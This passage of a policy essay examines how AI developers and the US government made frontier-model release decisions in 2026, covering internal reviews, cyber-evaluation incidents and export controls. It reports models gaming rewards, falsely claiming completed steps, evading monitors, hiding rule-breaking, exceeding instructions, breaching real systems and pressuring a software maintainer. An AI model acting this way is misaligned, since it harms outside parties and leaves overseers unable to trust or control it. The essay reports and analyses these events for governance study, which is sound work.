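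Several experts also thought the models had reached Critical, the level above High, at which OpenAI had promised to "halt further development" until it had specified adequate safeguards. Johnston thought a plain reading supported this but that it could be disputed. One version of the threshold requires a model to find unknown security flaws "of all severity levels", and it was unclear whether the flaws in the Hugging Face attack were serious enough. When asked whether the models met the threshold, OpenAI said only that it was reviewing the incident.

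A few weeks later, on August 7, the company reached the stricter conclusion that Astra, another model and then unreleased, might have Critical cyber capability. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company then began to monitor all use of Astra with tools and applied its strictest security rules to work involving the model. Much of that work stopped until staff could move it to safer systems. OpenAI also paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks, partly in response to the Hugging Face incident, and kept its largest planned run on hold. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on September 1, confirmed the classification and called Astra the first model the company had placed at that level.

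These measures took substantial resources. OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring system used about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitored. A company facing such demands has a reason to prefer the reading under which a requirement does not apply. Gallagher reports in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's safety framework, described "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities" under the original version. Karnofsky did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable judgements as a result.

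Astra shows that the pressure does not always determine the classification, but OpenAI still controlled much of what the classification required. The framework's halt lasts only until OpenAI has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard, which OpenAI itself writes. OpenAI also allowed some training of Astra to continue under the new rules and has said that it will revise the framework.

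### When an exemption is reasonable

The best argument for exempting GPT-4.1 was about its risk, which someone could check by comparing the model with stronger ones that had already passed review. Google's label "experimental" instead describes its plans for a product, and a model that anyone can use is no safer because its developer intends to change it.

Gallagher, who writes for the Midas Project and so is not a neutral source, describes two more cases. In February 2026 Google updated Deep Think, a mode of Gemini 3 for hard problems. The updated version scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of reasoning with abstract puzzles, against 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google's framework calls for new evaluations when an update brings "a material increase in performance". Asked about them, Google replied that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied. Google's reply concerned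 the underlying model, but the rule depends on performance. Google later added that it had run further safety evaluations. If so, its reviewers may have considered the question, though the public saw no results. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with a separate model card. Gallagher suspects that Deep Think had already been running on that newer model.

In the other case, xAI adopted a rule in August 2025 against deploying any model that lied more than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty. A week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which lied 71.9% of the time. According to Gallagher, xAI justified the release by saying that the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding. A narrow purpose can justify an exemption if it reduces the danger. Coding might increase the danger, since a coding model often acts on a user's files and systems, and a user who is falsely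 told that a job went well may not check.

The Future of Life Institute has urged Anthropic to replace qualitative thresholds with quantitative ones tied to risk. Clear numbers would make arguments like the one over "in conjunction with" less likely, but xAI already had a numerical limit and avoided it by deciding which models the limit covered.

### Late and missing reports across the industry

No organisation appears to keep a full public count of frontier models whose safety reports came late or never came. The nearest figures are for AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with some independence. According to the University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds*, researchers who compile an index of these agents found that only four of those they studied had their own system cards. The researchers judged that 13 agents had "frontier levels" of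 autonomy, and only four of those 13 disclosed any safety evaluations. Some developers may have published a card for the model inside the agent, but that would leave out risks from the agent's tools and memory, much as Google's answer about Deep Think left out what the new mode could do.

In August 2026 another group counted the training-data summaries that EU law requires from developers of general-purpose models. AIAL's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* found only one from a Chinese company, MiniMax. The summaries don't cover whether a model is safe, so the figures are little evidence about late safety reports, but they do suggest that documents are often missing even where the law requires them.

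A published report may not lead to any decision either. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (November 2025) recorded that Anthropic tested its models' hacking skills but had no formal threshold for them in its framework. No score would therefore have obliged Anthropic's staff to act, though they could still have chosen to act on a worrying one.

Anyone compiling the missing count would first need a list of the models that ought to have reports, and making that list would raise the same arguments about labels. AIAL had to consider whether GPT-5.6 Luna and GPT-5.6 Sol were one model or two. If OpenAI built Sol from Luna, one summary might cover both unless they differed significantly. AIAL plans to treat such models as separate in future, so a developer with nothing missing now could later be counted as missing a summary.

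## Claude Mythos Preview and the 2026 internet-connected tests: models in use before a release decision

A list of models that ought to have safety reports would usually omit models a company uses internally but has not released, although these may be its most capable. Anthropic's staff began working with Claude Mythos Preview six weeks before the company announced which outsiders could use it. Later in 2026, Anthropic and a British government institute disclosed that Claude models had reached other people's computer systems during tests. A review that starts only when a launch is planned would not have covered either situation.

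### Why internal use escapes review

Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) wrote in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, a report from Apollo Research, that the governance of internal deployment "appears absent", while policymakers were already working on external deployment. They thought the gap would matter more as models improved. Researchers are an AI company's scarcest workers, so a model that can do some of their work is especially valuable inside the company. A leading company could use such a model to build the next one faster, and might then release less to keep its advantage. They expected that some advanced systems might never leave the companies that built them.

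A model used inside a company may also have fewer safeguards and wider permissions than the version its customers use. The report focused on two dangers. A model covertly pursuing its own goals could corrupt the research it was helping with, including safety research, and a company could accumulate great power without outsiders noticing.

Stix and colleagues examined more than 20 passed and proposed legal texts in the United States and the European Union, and found that "deploy" could usually cover more than a public or commercial release, but only if someone interpreted it that way. Industries that handle dangerous biological agents, new chemicals and pesticides already limit who may use them inside an organisation. For AI, Stix and colleagues proposed a system card before internal use, a team to supervise that use and a board to oversee decisions about it. They also recommended testing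 for scheming, Apollo's own speciality.

Stix and colleagues thought it plausible that companies used their best models with minimal scrutiny, but acknowledged that there was no public evidence for or against this. Anthropic published some evidence on the question a year later.

### The 24-hour review

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview describes the company's earlier practice, in which employees could use a new model version as soon as someone judged it ready, based on capability and safety tests during training. They could also run it in agentic tools, where a model carries out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. Someone therefore decided that the model was ready, but there was no separate step for considering whether it might act against Anthropic from inside the company's own systems.

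Mythos Preview showed signs of a large jump in ability while still in training. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that in February the company discarded three days of training after the model began to game its rewards. Before letting staff use the model widely, Anthropic for the first time arranged a 24-hour review of the model's alignment, meaning whether it would behave as its developers intended.

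During those 24 hours, only a small group could test the model, and it was not available in agentic tools. Specialists in alignment, security and interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model) ran about a dozen assessments at once. In one, another AI model put Mythos Preview into invented situations and looked for bad behaviour. The team also assessed a version altered to suppress its awareness of being tested. They checked whether the model could evade safeguards, whether it deliberately underperformed on tests of dangerous abilities, and how well it could reason without writing its reasoning down. They replayed a week of real staff requests to coding agents. Security specialists tried to get the model to steal its own weights (the numbers that make up a model) or the company's most important cryptographic keys.

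Anthropic reports that the model refused to steal anything and that the team found no sign of coherent harmful goals. But the model was better than its predecessor at completing hidden side tasks without a monitor noticing, and it sometimes claimed to have carried out steps in its work that it had not. The team recommended going ahead, and research leaders reviewed the recommendation and lifted the block. The first version became available to staff on February 24, 2026.

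This was a real decision point with a cautious default, because the model was not available in the agentic tools until specific people had considered the evidence. An engineer who doubted whether an untested model should have access to the company's systems would have had a way to raise the question.

### What a day of testing left out

Anthropic concluded that the review was worth having and promised to repeat it for future models, but found that it had missed the worst behaviour. A few dozen significant incidents followed in internal use, nearly all of them involving early versions of the model. In one, the model put an employee's technical material on a public web page against their wishes. In another, a researcher asked it to stop a single evaluation, and it shut down everyone else's similar evaluations, despite a warning to be careful. In fewer than one in 100,000 interactions, it broke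 a rule and then tried to hide what it had done.

The review missed these problems partly because they were rare and tended to arise in very long sessions, which automated tests imitate badly. A small group of testers also couldn't try as many uses of the model as the whole company would. Anthropic added that the 24-hour limit had "encouraged focus on the most blatant failures".

Before the model went into wider use, the company was already "most concerned about" long sessions, but the review's one-day limit kept staff from examining this concern properly. Such a limit works as a mobilization of bias because it favours questions that staff can answer in a day.

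Whether this produced a nondecision depends on whether the research leaders knew that the team had barely tested long sessions. If the recommendation included this, they accepted the risk knowingly; otherwise, they never had to consider it. Anthropic identified some of the review's weaknesses only in a later retrospective, and says it was "not aware of the level of risk" when it first deployed the model internally. The leaders therefore probably did not understand the full risk, though they could still have known about the gap in testing.

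A longer block might not have solved the problem, because Anthropic found the worst behaviour by monitoring real work and says such behaviour remains hard to evaluate any other way. It could have opened the agentic tools to a few teams first and monitored their use for several weeks. This would have provided long sessions to study without exposing the whole company, but staff elsewhere would have had to wait for a model they found very useful.

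### The limited release in April

On April 7, Anthropic announced that it would not make Mythos Preview generally available. It offered the model to selected organisations that maintain important software, and restricted its use to cybersecurity work. The main reason was that the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers, a skill that would also help attackers.

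The system card released with this announcement is more than 240 pages long. Some of the contrast with the 24-hour review was unavoidable, because by April Anthropic had six weeks of internal use to learn from. But Anthropic also gave itself much more time to decide what outsiders could do with the model than to decide what the model could do inside the company.

Anthropic states in a footnote that its decision not to release the model generally "does not stem from" the requirements of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. The policy does require Anthropic to publish a discussion if it releases a model "significantly more capable" than those in its last risk report. Anthropic published one, but used the word "release" inconsistently. It wrote that it had decided to release the model to a small number of partners, but another footnote states that "the model has not been released".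 A company less willing to publish could have cited that footnote to argue that the requirement did not apply.

Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), dated the same day, is mostly about internal use. Staff were using Mythos Preview in research, model training, security and the design of safeguards, sometimes with little human involvement. The model could not manage access controls, but Anthropic wrote that limits on its permissions were not enough to rule out any of the six kinds of harm it studied, which included sabotaging safety research and corrupting the training data of future models. Anthropic judged the overall risk "very low, but higher than for previous models". It had also found errors in its own training, monitoring, evaluation and security, and warned that the same standard of care would be insufficient for more capable models.

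Most of the risks in this document began when staff started using the model in February. Anthropic published its assessment of them only when it gave outside partners access.

### The risk report of February 24

Anthropic published its first Risk Report, a general assessment of the dangers from its models, on the day Mythos Preview went into internal use. The most capable model in the report was the older Claude Opus 4.6. After the system card came out, commenters on an online forum noticed that the dates matched and asked whether the report should have covered Mythos Preview.

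Whether Mythos Preview belonged in the Risk Report depends on a clause in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. A Risk Report must cover every publicly deployed model, and it must also cover a model that only staff can use "when we determine" that the model could add significant risks to those of the public ones. In the system card, Anthropic summarizes the scope more simply, saying that Risk Reports "cover all of our models at the time of publication", which would include Mythos Preview if staff already had access when the report was published. The policy's own wording should count for more than this summary.

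There is a good argument that the clause applied, because it requires only that a model "could" pose significant extra risks, and Anthropic had been worried enough about this one to create a new review for it. In April the company found that the risk was higher than before.

Anthropic could reply that the review had just ended without finding harmful goals, and that a risk can increase and still be too low to be significant. If the report came out on February 24 before the model became available that day, there was not yet any internal deployment to report. One commenter pointed out that a company trying to keep the model out of the report could have waited until February 25 to deploy it. This is evidence against deliberate evasion, but it doesn't settle whether the clause applied.

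Anthropic does not appear to have answered the question publicly. The closest it has come is saying in the system card that it did not know the level of risk when it first deployed the model, which suggests that nobody had made the determination by February 24.

The words "when we determine" make that possible. Under the clause, an internal model stays out of the report unless someone at Anthropic determines that it could pose significant extra risks, and the clause does not itself require anyone to consider the question. If the people responsible considered Mythos Preview and judged that it did not qualify, they made a decision. If someone on the review team thought the model belonged in the report but the text was already final, there may have been a nondecision. Or nobody may have connected the two documents, which would be an oversight. An oversight is at least as likely as the other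 explanations, because the report was probably close to finished before the 24-hour review began, but only internal records could confirm it.

### Tests with a connection to the outside world

Developers also test models before release, and these tests can affect outsiders. After OpenAI disclosed on July 21 that its models had broken into Hugging Face's systems, Anthropic began searching its own test records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems.

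The models were supposed to find a hidden piece of information in a fictional computer network. Anthropic had told them they were in a simulation without internet access, but the connection was open. In the most serious case, a model obtained login credentials and reached a database containing several hundred rows of a company's real data. In another, a model made harmful software that was publicly available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. The two victims Anthropic had managed to contact by the end of July had not noticed anything.

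In September Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident, from January 2026, which its first search had missed. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no others as severe.

Nobody approved these models' access to the internet. The security company Irregular had built the test environments, and neither it nor Anthropic knew that they were connected. In its July account, Anthropic attributed the problem to both a "misconfiguration" and a "misunderstanding" between the two companies. One engineer's mistake could explain a misconfiguration, but a misunderstanding suggests that the companies had different ideas about the setup, or that each thought the other had checked it. If so, nobody may have been responsible for making sure the environments were isolated.

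Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), by contrast, deliberately gives models open internet access and disables some of their safety filters to find the limits of what they can do, according to its *Incident Report* (2026). On July 28, its security team noticed unusual data leaving its research systems. Dunton's *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing* (2026) reports that agents built on Anthropic's and OpenAI's models had tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project and had created fake identities to pressure its maintainer. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that one of its models, Claude Mythos 5, went beyond the intended scope in nine of 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations.

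AISI decided to give the agents internet access but left much else about the test undecided. The law firm Pinsent Masons reports that AISI had not explicitly told the agents what they were prohibited from doing online. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports that AISI also had no purpose-built system for monitoring the test in real time.

Internet access was standard in AISI's cyber tests at the time. Someone had evidently approved the practice earlier, so the access was not a nondecision. But nobody has to reconsider a standard practice when a more capable model arrives, and the earlier decision had become the default for Mythos 5. The failure to reconsider it would be a nondecision if someone at AISI had doubted that it suited the new model but had found no occasion to say so. There is no public evidence that this happened. AISI has since stopped enabling internet access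 as standard.

### Is a misconfiguration a nondecision?

In the tests that Irregular built, the open internet connection was an error, because Anthropic had already decided that the models should not have internet access and had written this into the models' instructions.

It is harder to explain why the error lasted from January to July. Nobody had to confirm that a test was isolated before starting it. The lack of this requirement might be a nondecision, even though the misconfiguration was not.

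Anthropic's staff knew of a related danger. In April the company reported that Mythos Preview had got around network restrictions and reached the internet in about 0.01% of training episodes. In the same month, its security team began a company-wide effort to strengthen its defences, and Anthropic moved roughly 150 product engineers to work on security, reliability and privacy. In August, Anthropic acknowledged that this effort had overlooked evaluations, especially those run by third parties.

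One possible reason is that people assumed tests could do little harm. In July Anthropic observed that a test containing only fictional scenarios "may appear to be low-risk". The tests also ran on machines with no access to Anthropic's sensitive systems or customer data. Staff who were mainly trying to protect those systems had little reason to inspect a contractor's test environment, where the people at risk were outsiders. This would be a mobilization of bias if it kept someone's concern from being heard.

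No one at Anthropic or Irregular is publicly known to have worried about the contractor's test environments before July and failed to get the matter considered. Without evidence of that, the missing check looks like an oversight. The speed of Anthropic's search supports this. Staff found suspicious transcripts on the day they started looking and had identified three incidents by the next day. No one at Anthropic seems to have resisted the question once someone asked it, whereas activists in Gary pressed their city for years.

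An independent inquiry may find more. Anthropic's signed agreement with METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, gives METR access to transcripts and to employees, who may share confidential information. An email or meeting note from the spring could show that an apparent oversight was in fact a nondecision.

Anthropic's first explanation of the incidents also influenced which questions seemed to need an answer. In July it called the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, which implied that the main task was to close the connection. In September it withdrew that judgement, saying it had relied too much on what the models said they believed. It now thought the models had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing and had been reckless.

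This raised concerns about the models that better network settings could not fix. In a simulation of one incident, Mythos 5 took severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for each of two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, and it found that the safeguards on its public Fable 5 model would have blocked the three main incidents. But its pre-release tests had not revealed misalignment this severe, so it added tests for this behaviour.

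### From an assumption to a check

Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations on July 23, the day it found the first suspicious transcripts. It resumed them under new rules, which it also asked outside testers to adopt if they used unreleased models with reduced safeguards.

| | Before the July disclosures | Under the August rules |
|---|---|---|
| Internet access | Off by design in most cyber tests | Off by default, with exceptions considered case by case |
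| Proof of isolation | Reliance on the environment's configuration | A check before every evaluation |
| Instructions in the four incidents | A statement that the model had no internet access, without a list of permitted targets | An instruction not to use the internet, with explicit limits on targets and actions |
| Monitoring | Usually an automated review of some transcripts afterwards | A monitor that can end a run and alert a person |

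The check matters most for who decides. Tests could previously go ahead on the assumption that they were isolated. Under the new rules, someone has to confirm this first, so a person should notice an open connection before the model can use it. To make an exception for an evaluation of an unreleased model that needs the internet, Anthropic and the outside tester are to judge whether they can reliably detect and stop a run that goes out of bounds. The rules do not specify who has the final say if they disagree.

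The August rules dealt with cyber tests, but Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on October 9, describes less serious cases elsewhere. Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have, and got around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee. Some of the websites belonged to federal, state and local government agencies in the United States. Anthropic said the effects were minimal. It briefed the White House and notified each agency.

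Southern (2026) reported in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that Anthropic also cut live web access for its internal evaluations. This explicit decision reversed the default. While the suspension lasts, evaluations stay off the live web, including those unrelated to hacking, unless someone decides to restore access.

The suspension has a drawback, because a model may behave differently on imitation websites. In April, Anthropic estimated that Mythos Preview privately considered whether it was being tested in about 29% of transcripts from its main set of behavioural tests. Less realistic test environments could raise that figure and make good results harder to trust. In July, Anthropic had called for a wider discussion of how to weigh the realism of internet access against its dangers.

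The suspension also covers only evaluations, while some of the October cases came from ordinary internal use. Staff can hardly do without the web there, since much of the work they give to agents depends on it. Anthropic uses isolation or automatic blocking for its most autonomous internal agents, and in August it said it had extended its offline monitoring to most other internal use of frontier agents. Offline monitoring reviews what a model has already done, so it can reveal that a model sent a form to a government agency by mistake only after the agency has received it.

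## The United States, 2023 to 2026: release control without a written procedure

A government can order a company to answer a question that the company's own rules let it skip. The US Senate held hearings in 2023 and 2024 on what to require of AI companies, but by December 2026 Congress had not passed a law governing the release of frontier models. Trump administration officials had begun to control releases without such a law, mostly through private requests and letters.

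### Six hearings on AI oversight

Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, studied six hearings of a Senate Judiciary subcommittee, at which 21 witnesses gave 15 hours of testimony. She sorted passages, mostly about three lines long, into themes. She drew on Lukes's account of how power shapes what people want and the political theorist Langdon Winner's work on how beliefs about progress affect the way people treat new technology.

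Leach found that industry witnesses often voiced three assumptions, which senators then adopted: that AI would bring enormous benefits, that its development was inevitable, and that the American companies building it were advancing American values. Senators also tended to drop the witnesses' caveats. Altman testified that OpenAI's systems could not yet help cure cancer or address climate change. But at the next hearing, the subcommittee's chairman, Richard Blumenthal, listed both among AI's "enormously productive uses".

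The belief in inevitability matters most for releases. Senator Cory Booker said there was "no way to put this genie in the bottle". Two of the witnesses, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, had signed an open letter asking for a pause of at least six months in training the most powerful systems. Blumenthal said of a pause, "I don't think it's going to happen." This forecast let him skip the question of whether a pause would be a good idea.

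The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, makes a broader version of the argument. It says companies talk as though artificial general intelligence, a hoped-for AI that could do most of what people can, is always just ahead and another company will build it if they don't. AI Now thinks this gives governments an excuse "to sit on their hands". It adds that warnings about human extinction have also narrowed the debate to whether AI should speed up or slow down.

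Leach has good evidence that some senators shared these assumptions, but less evidence that the assumptions prevented anything. She set out to find shared beliefs, and she presents examples of each theme instead of counts. She also overstates the industry's dominance when she describes ten of sixteen participants as its representatives. Her appendix lists 21 witnesses and classes only eight simply as technology industry. Five more had past or partial ties to it, but Bengio was one of these.

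The pause is not a clear nondecision either, because its supporters had raised it publicly and the chairman had mentioned it, although nobody put it to a vote. It would be a clearer example if a senator had wanted to propose a pause but had given up because colleagues thought it hopeless.

A pluralist like Dahl would reply that Americans fight over AI policy in the open. *Government control of AI has begun*, Transformer's weekly briefing from around the start of May 2026, describes several such fights, of which the industry won some and lost others. Technology companies widely opposed a bill barring minors from using AI companions, but a Senate committee voted unanimously to advance it. Florida's House speaker blocked the governor's AI bill, and Maine's governor vetoed a moratorium on data centres. A political group backed by Meta and Google spent $2.4 million on California legislative races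 in four days.

But a fight over children's chatbots may be weak evidence about the release of frontier models. Transformer reported that sceptics feared a weak child-safety law would let politicians claim to have acted on AI while harder subjects, such as cybersecurity, stayed deadlocked. Crenson found something similar in cities where interest in business development drew attention away from dirty air.

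### Five interventions in 2026

While Congress debated, the executive branch intervened in releases five times.

| Intervention | Who decided | Legal authority | Published reasons | Way to object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April: objection to wider access to Mythos Preview | Unnamed officials | None cited | None | Ignore the objection |
| June 2: order on voluntary early access | The president | General presidential powers | A statement of purpose in the order | Decline to take part |
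| June 12: export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | The commerce secretary | Export control law | None at the time | Apply for a licence, negotiate or sue |
| June 26: limited first release of GPT-5.6 | OpenAI, at the government's request | None cited | None | Refuse the request |
| August: framework for early access | Officials acting under the June order | The June order | None, and the framework is secret | Unknown |

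**Mythos Preview.** Anthropic chose to offer this model only to selected organisations. It then wanted to add about 70 more, for a total of roughly 120, according to The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*. Officials told the company they disagreed with the plan, The Edge Singapore reported, citing an unnamed administration official. They reportedly feared that the model's hacking abilities would reach the wrong hands, and that Anthropic lacked the computing power to serve both the government and more customers. Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026) quotes Anthropic's spokesperson as replying that "Compute is not a constraint", but nobody published evidence on either concern.

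Transformer noted that the White House had no specific authority to block a model and no threshold for doing so. Anthropic could in theory have gone ahead, but it complied. It was already in court with the Pentagon, which had labelled it a supply chain risk after a dispute over military use of its models. Accounts differ on whether the government's message was a request, an objection or an order. A company can decline a request or challenge an order in court, but it is hard to know how to answer an objection whose legal force is unclear.

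The White House had been ready to sign a nearly identical version of the June order in late May and had invited AI executives to the ceremony, but abruptly postponed the signing, according to Lennett's *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (2026). Just Security attributed the delay to concern that the order might slow American companies in their race with China. The May draft would have given the government up to 90 days with a new model. Some industry officials wanted 14, and Trump settled on 30, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). This was ordinary bargaining that ended in an explicit, published decision.

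The order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) leaves the director of the National Security Agency to decide which models are "covered frontier models", using a classified test of their cyber skills. Developers may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners". That period could end well before the public launch.

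The order has no instructions for what to do if officials find a danger during those 30 days, so by default the company goes ahead as planned. One clause rules out reading this part of the order as authority for mandatory licensing or preclearance. Another preserves departments' existing legal powers, which left the Commerce Department free to use export controls ten days later. The order also creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court.

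### The letter of June 12

Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9. The US and British governments had reviewed it beforehand, according to CEPA, a foreign policy institute. Officials had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release, according to an Axios report quoted in Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*.

On June 12, Anthropic received a letter signed by the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. It required a licence before any foreign person, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, could access Fable 5 or the related Mythos 5 (Mayer Brown, *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models*, 2026). Anthropic could not reliably tell its foreign users from its American ones, so it switched both models off for everyone.

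The letter gave no details of the danger. Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it understood officials had learned of a way to bypass the model's safeguards, essentially by asking it to read some code and fix the flaws. The company said it had reviewed a demonstration and found only minor, already known vulnerabilities that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could also find. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this conclusion, but the government published nothing that would let outsiders check it.

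The legal basis was an "is-informed" letter, which privately notifies one company that it needs a licence. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026), Commerce had often used such letters for sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, but never so broadly. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), Rozenshtein thought the legal authority was plausible but the facts were unclear.

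Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* is more doubtful. Under the export rules, giving a foreigner inside the United States access to technology counts as an export only if that access "releases" the technology. A person who sends Fable a prompt receives an answer but never sees the model's weights or code. Commerce could reply that foreign laboratories can train their own models on enough of those answers. But the same rules exempt the machine-readable form of ordinary software, even though a determined engineer can reconstruct the original code from it. In addition, one regulation that Commerce cited concerns military intelligence uses in a limited set of countries, while the letter covered all foreign nationals. A company called Legion Legaltech challenged the directive in court on June 23, but Anthropic negotiated instead.

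In July Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, told a House committee that no other department had formally reviewed the action. The State, Defense and Energy departments review applications for export licences, but the bureau doesn't need their approval to send an is-informed letter, according to S&P Global (2026). The choice of procedure therefore determined who could object before the models went offline. Kessler said the decision rested on a risk evaluation and "wasn't based on a phone call", but he would not confirm or deny a report that Amazon's chief executive had complained to the White House beforehand.

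Commerce lifted the restrictions in two steps. Fortune (2026) reported that on June 26 it let Anthropic give Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners" but kept the restrictions on Fable 5. On June 30 Lutnick wrote that neither model still needed a licence, and Anthropic restored global access to Fable 5 the next day. According to DW, he attributed the change to Anthropic's promises, which included proactively detecting and addressing security risks. Nobody published a test that the models had failed on June 12 but passed by June 30.

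The shutdown also weakens the claim that nobody could reverse a model's release. One letter can be enough to shut down a model that runs only on computers its developer controls, though it would have done little about a model whose weights anyone can download.

### GPT-5.6 and the secret framework

OpenAI had planned to make GPT-5.6 widely available on June 26, but instead began with a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. Altman called this "bad news" and explained that the government had asked for a limited preview. On July 8 Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" for a broad launch, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026). The public release followed on July 9. *Coleman's AI Policy Update (August 3–7, 2026)* points out that the framework the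 June order called for did not yet exist, so the government had asked for the limits before finishing any rules on early access.

Officials reportedly finalised the framework in early August and briefed Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI on it. Coleman reports that it excludes models that anyone can download, study and modify. The administration did not publish it. When Conner (2026) reviewed the matter for Lawfare on October 13 in *The Many Open Questions*, the public still did not know which models it covered, who was allowed to read it, or whether it stopped companies from sharing models with foreign governments. In November, The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework.

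### Is this licensing?

Conner also wrote the Center for American Progress article, which argues that the government has created a de facto licensing system. In his view, the government now decides what standards the most powerful models must meet, who gets them early and when the public can have them. He accepts that OpenAI may have agreed voluntarily to limit GPT-5.6, but thinks it was bound to notice what had happened to Anthropic two weeks earlier.

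Kessler's testimony supports him. When a congressman asked how the government could make the next company come forward under a voluntary scheme, Kessler answered that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models".

The administration can point to the clause in its order that disclaims licensing. Anthropic also released Fable 5 after officials asked it to wait, which would be illegal under a true licensing system. But the government had the model taken offline three days later, so the example offers little reassurance to a company thinking of refusing.

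The term "de facto licensing" fits what happened to Anthropic and OpenAI in June and July. Whether it describes a lasting system depends on what the framework requires, and especially on what happens when officials and a developer disagree. Licensing systems normally have applicants, criteria and refusals that someone can challenge. AI developers may need similar permission without having those protections.

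The threat could also work without anyone using it, as U.S. Steel's reputation did in Gary. OpenAI, by contrast, received an explicit request from officials who had just shown their power. But if a company now drops a planned release because it expects trouble from Washington, there may be no request to discover.

### Missing laws and secret decisions

The lack of a federal law may partly result from nondecisions. Researchers had warned for years that AI models would affect national security and proposed many ways to respond. The blogger thezvi, in *The AI Ad-Hoc Prior Restraint Era Begins*, writes that organisations suggesting review before release "were essentially run out of town on a rail". If so, their treatment may have discouraged others. But he favours some form of review himself. Also, a proposal that attracts public abuse has got further than the complaints of Springdale's school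 administrators, which nobody heard.

On July 23, 2026, House members introduced two rival bills on emergency powers over AI (MINT Research, 2026). The subject was by then before Congress, whose failure to legislate since is delay rather than a nondecision.

The administration's interventions were also decisions. Someone chose to oppose the expansion of Mythos Preview, to send the June letter and to keep the framework secret, even where the public doesn't know who.

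Secrecy limits the issues other people can raise. According to thezvi, the European Union was pressing Anthropic to give important European companies access to Mythos Preview, and Anthropic was willing. When Washington objected, those companies had no official finding to dispute. RUSI, a British defence think tank, describes a "quiet relocation" of the question of access from open politics into national security, where fewer people can take part.

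Other matters may never have come up for decision even inside the government. If GPT-5.5 could find the same flaws as Fable 5, someone should have considered whether to treat the two models alike. If an official had this concern but no occasion to raise it because the letter concerned only one company, that would be evidence of a nondecision, but no such official has come forward.

### For and against discretion

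Discretion lets officials act quickly. A newly discovered way around a model's safeguards can spread within hours, while Congress needs months or years to pass a law. Secrecy also has legitimate uses, since publishing details of the flaw would help attackers and publishing a test might help developers train a model to pass it. Critics accept some of this. Transformer argues that private companies should not decide alone who gets a model with military significance, and Conner concedes that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate.

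The argument from speed is strongest for Fable 5, which was already in use when the letter arrived. It is weaker for Mythos Preview, because Anthropic was waiting to expand access and officials could have kept the existing limits in place while they wrote down their reasons.

Neil Chilson, whom thezvi cites, argues that arbitrary and informal decisions can be worse than formal regulation because they favour people with connections. The administration's quarrel with Anthropic makes this concern more than theoretical. In April, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had told Congress that "an ideological lunatic" ran the company. His remark doesn't show that the June letter was retaliation, and Commerce may have had sound intelligence. But without published reasons, outsiders can't easily tell whether the decision was based on security or vindictiveness.

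Mistakes are also harder to catch. A researcher quoted by the free-market R Street Institute said the people who found the supposed flaw in Fable 5 had been "asking questions normal defenders would ask AI". If she is right, a department outside Commerce might have noticed the error before Anthropic cut off its customers.

Anthropic wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases under a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". An article in War on the Rocks proposes an emergency power with written determinations, strict time limits and court review. Officials could still act within hours and keep the technical details classified, but they would soon have to justify the action to someone who could overturn it.

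Security is a poor reason for keeping the whole framework secret. Officials could withhold the cyber tests and still publish who decides whether a model is covered, how long that person has to decide, and what a company can do if it disagrees.

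## California, New York and the European Union: laws that make developers decide in writing

American officials took Fable 5 offline with a private letter. California, New York and the European Union have instead written down in advance what a developer must do when it releases a frontier model. All three let the developer decide whether to release the model, but only the European rules expect it to conclude first that the risk is acceptable.

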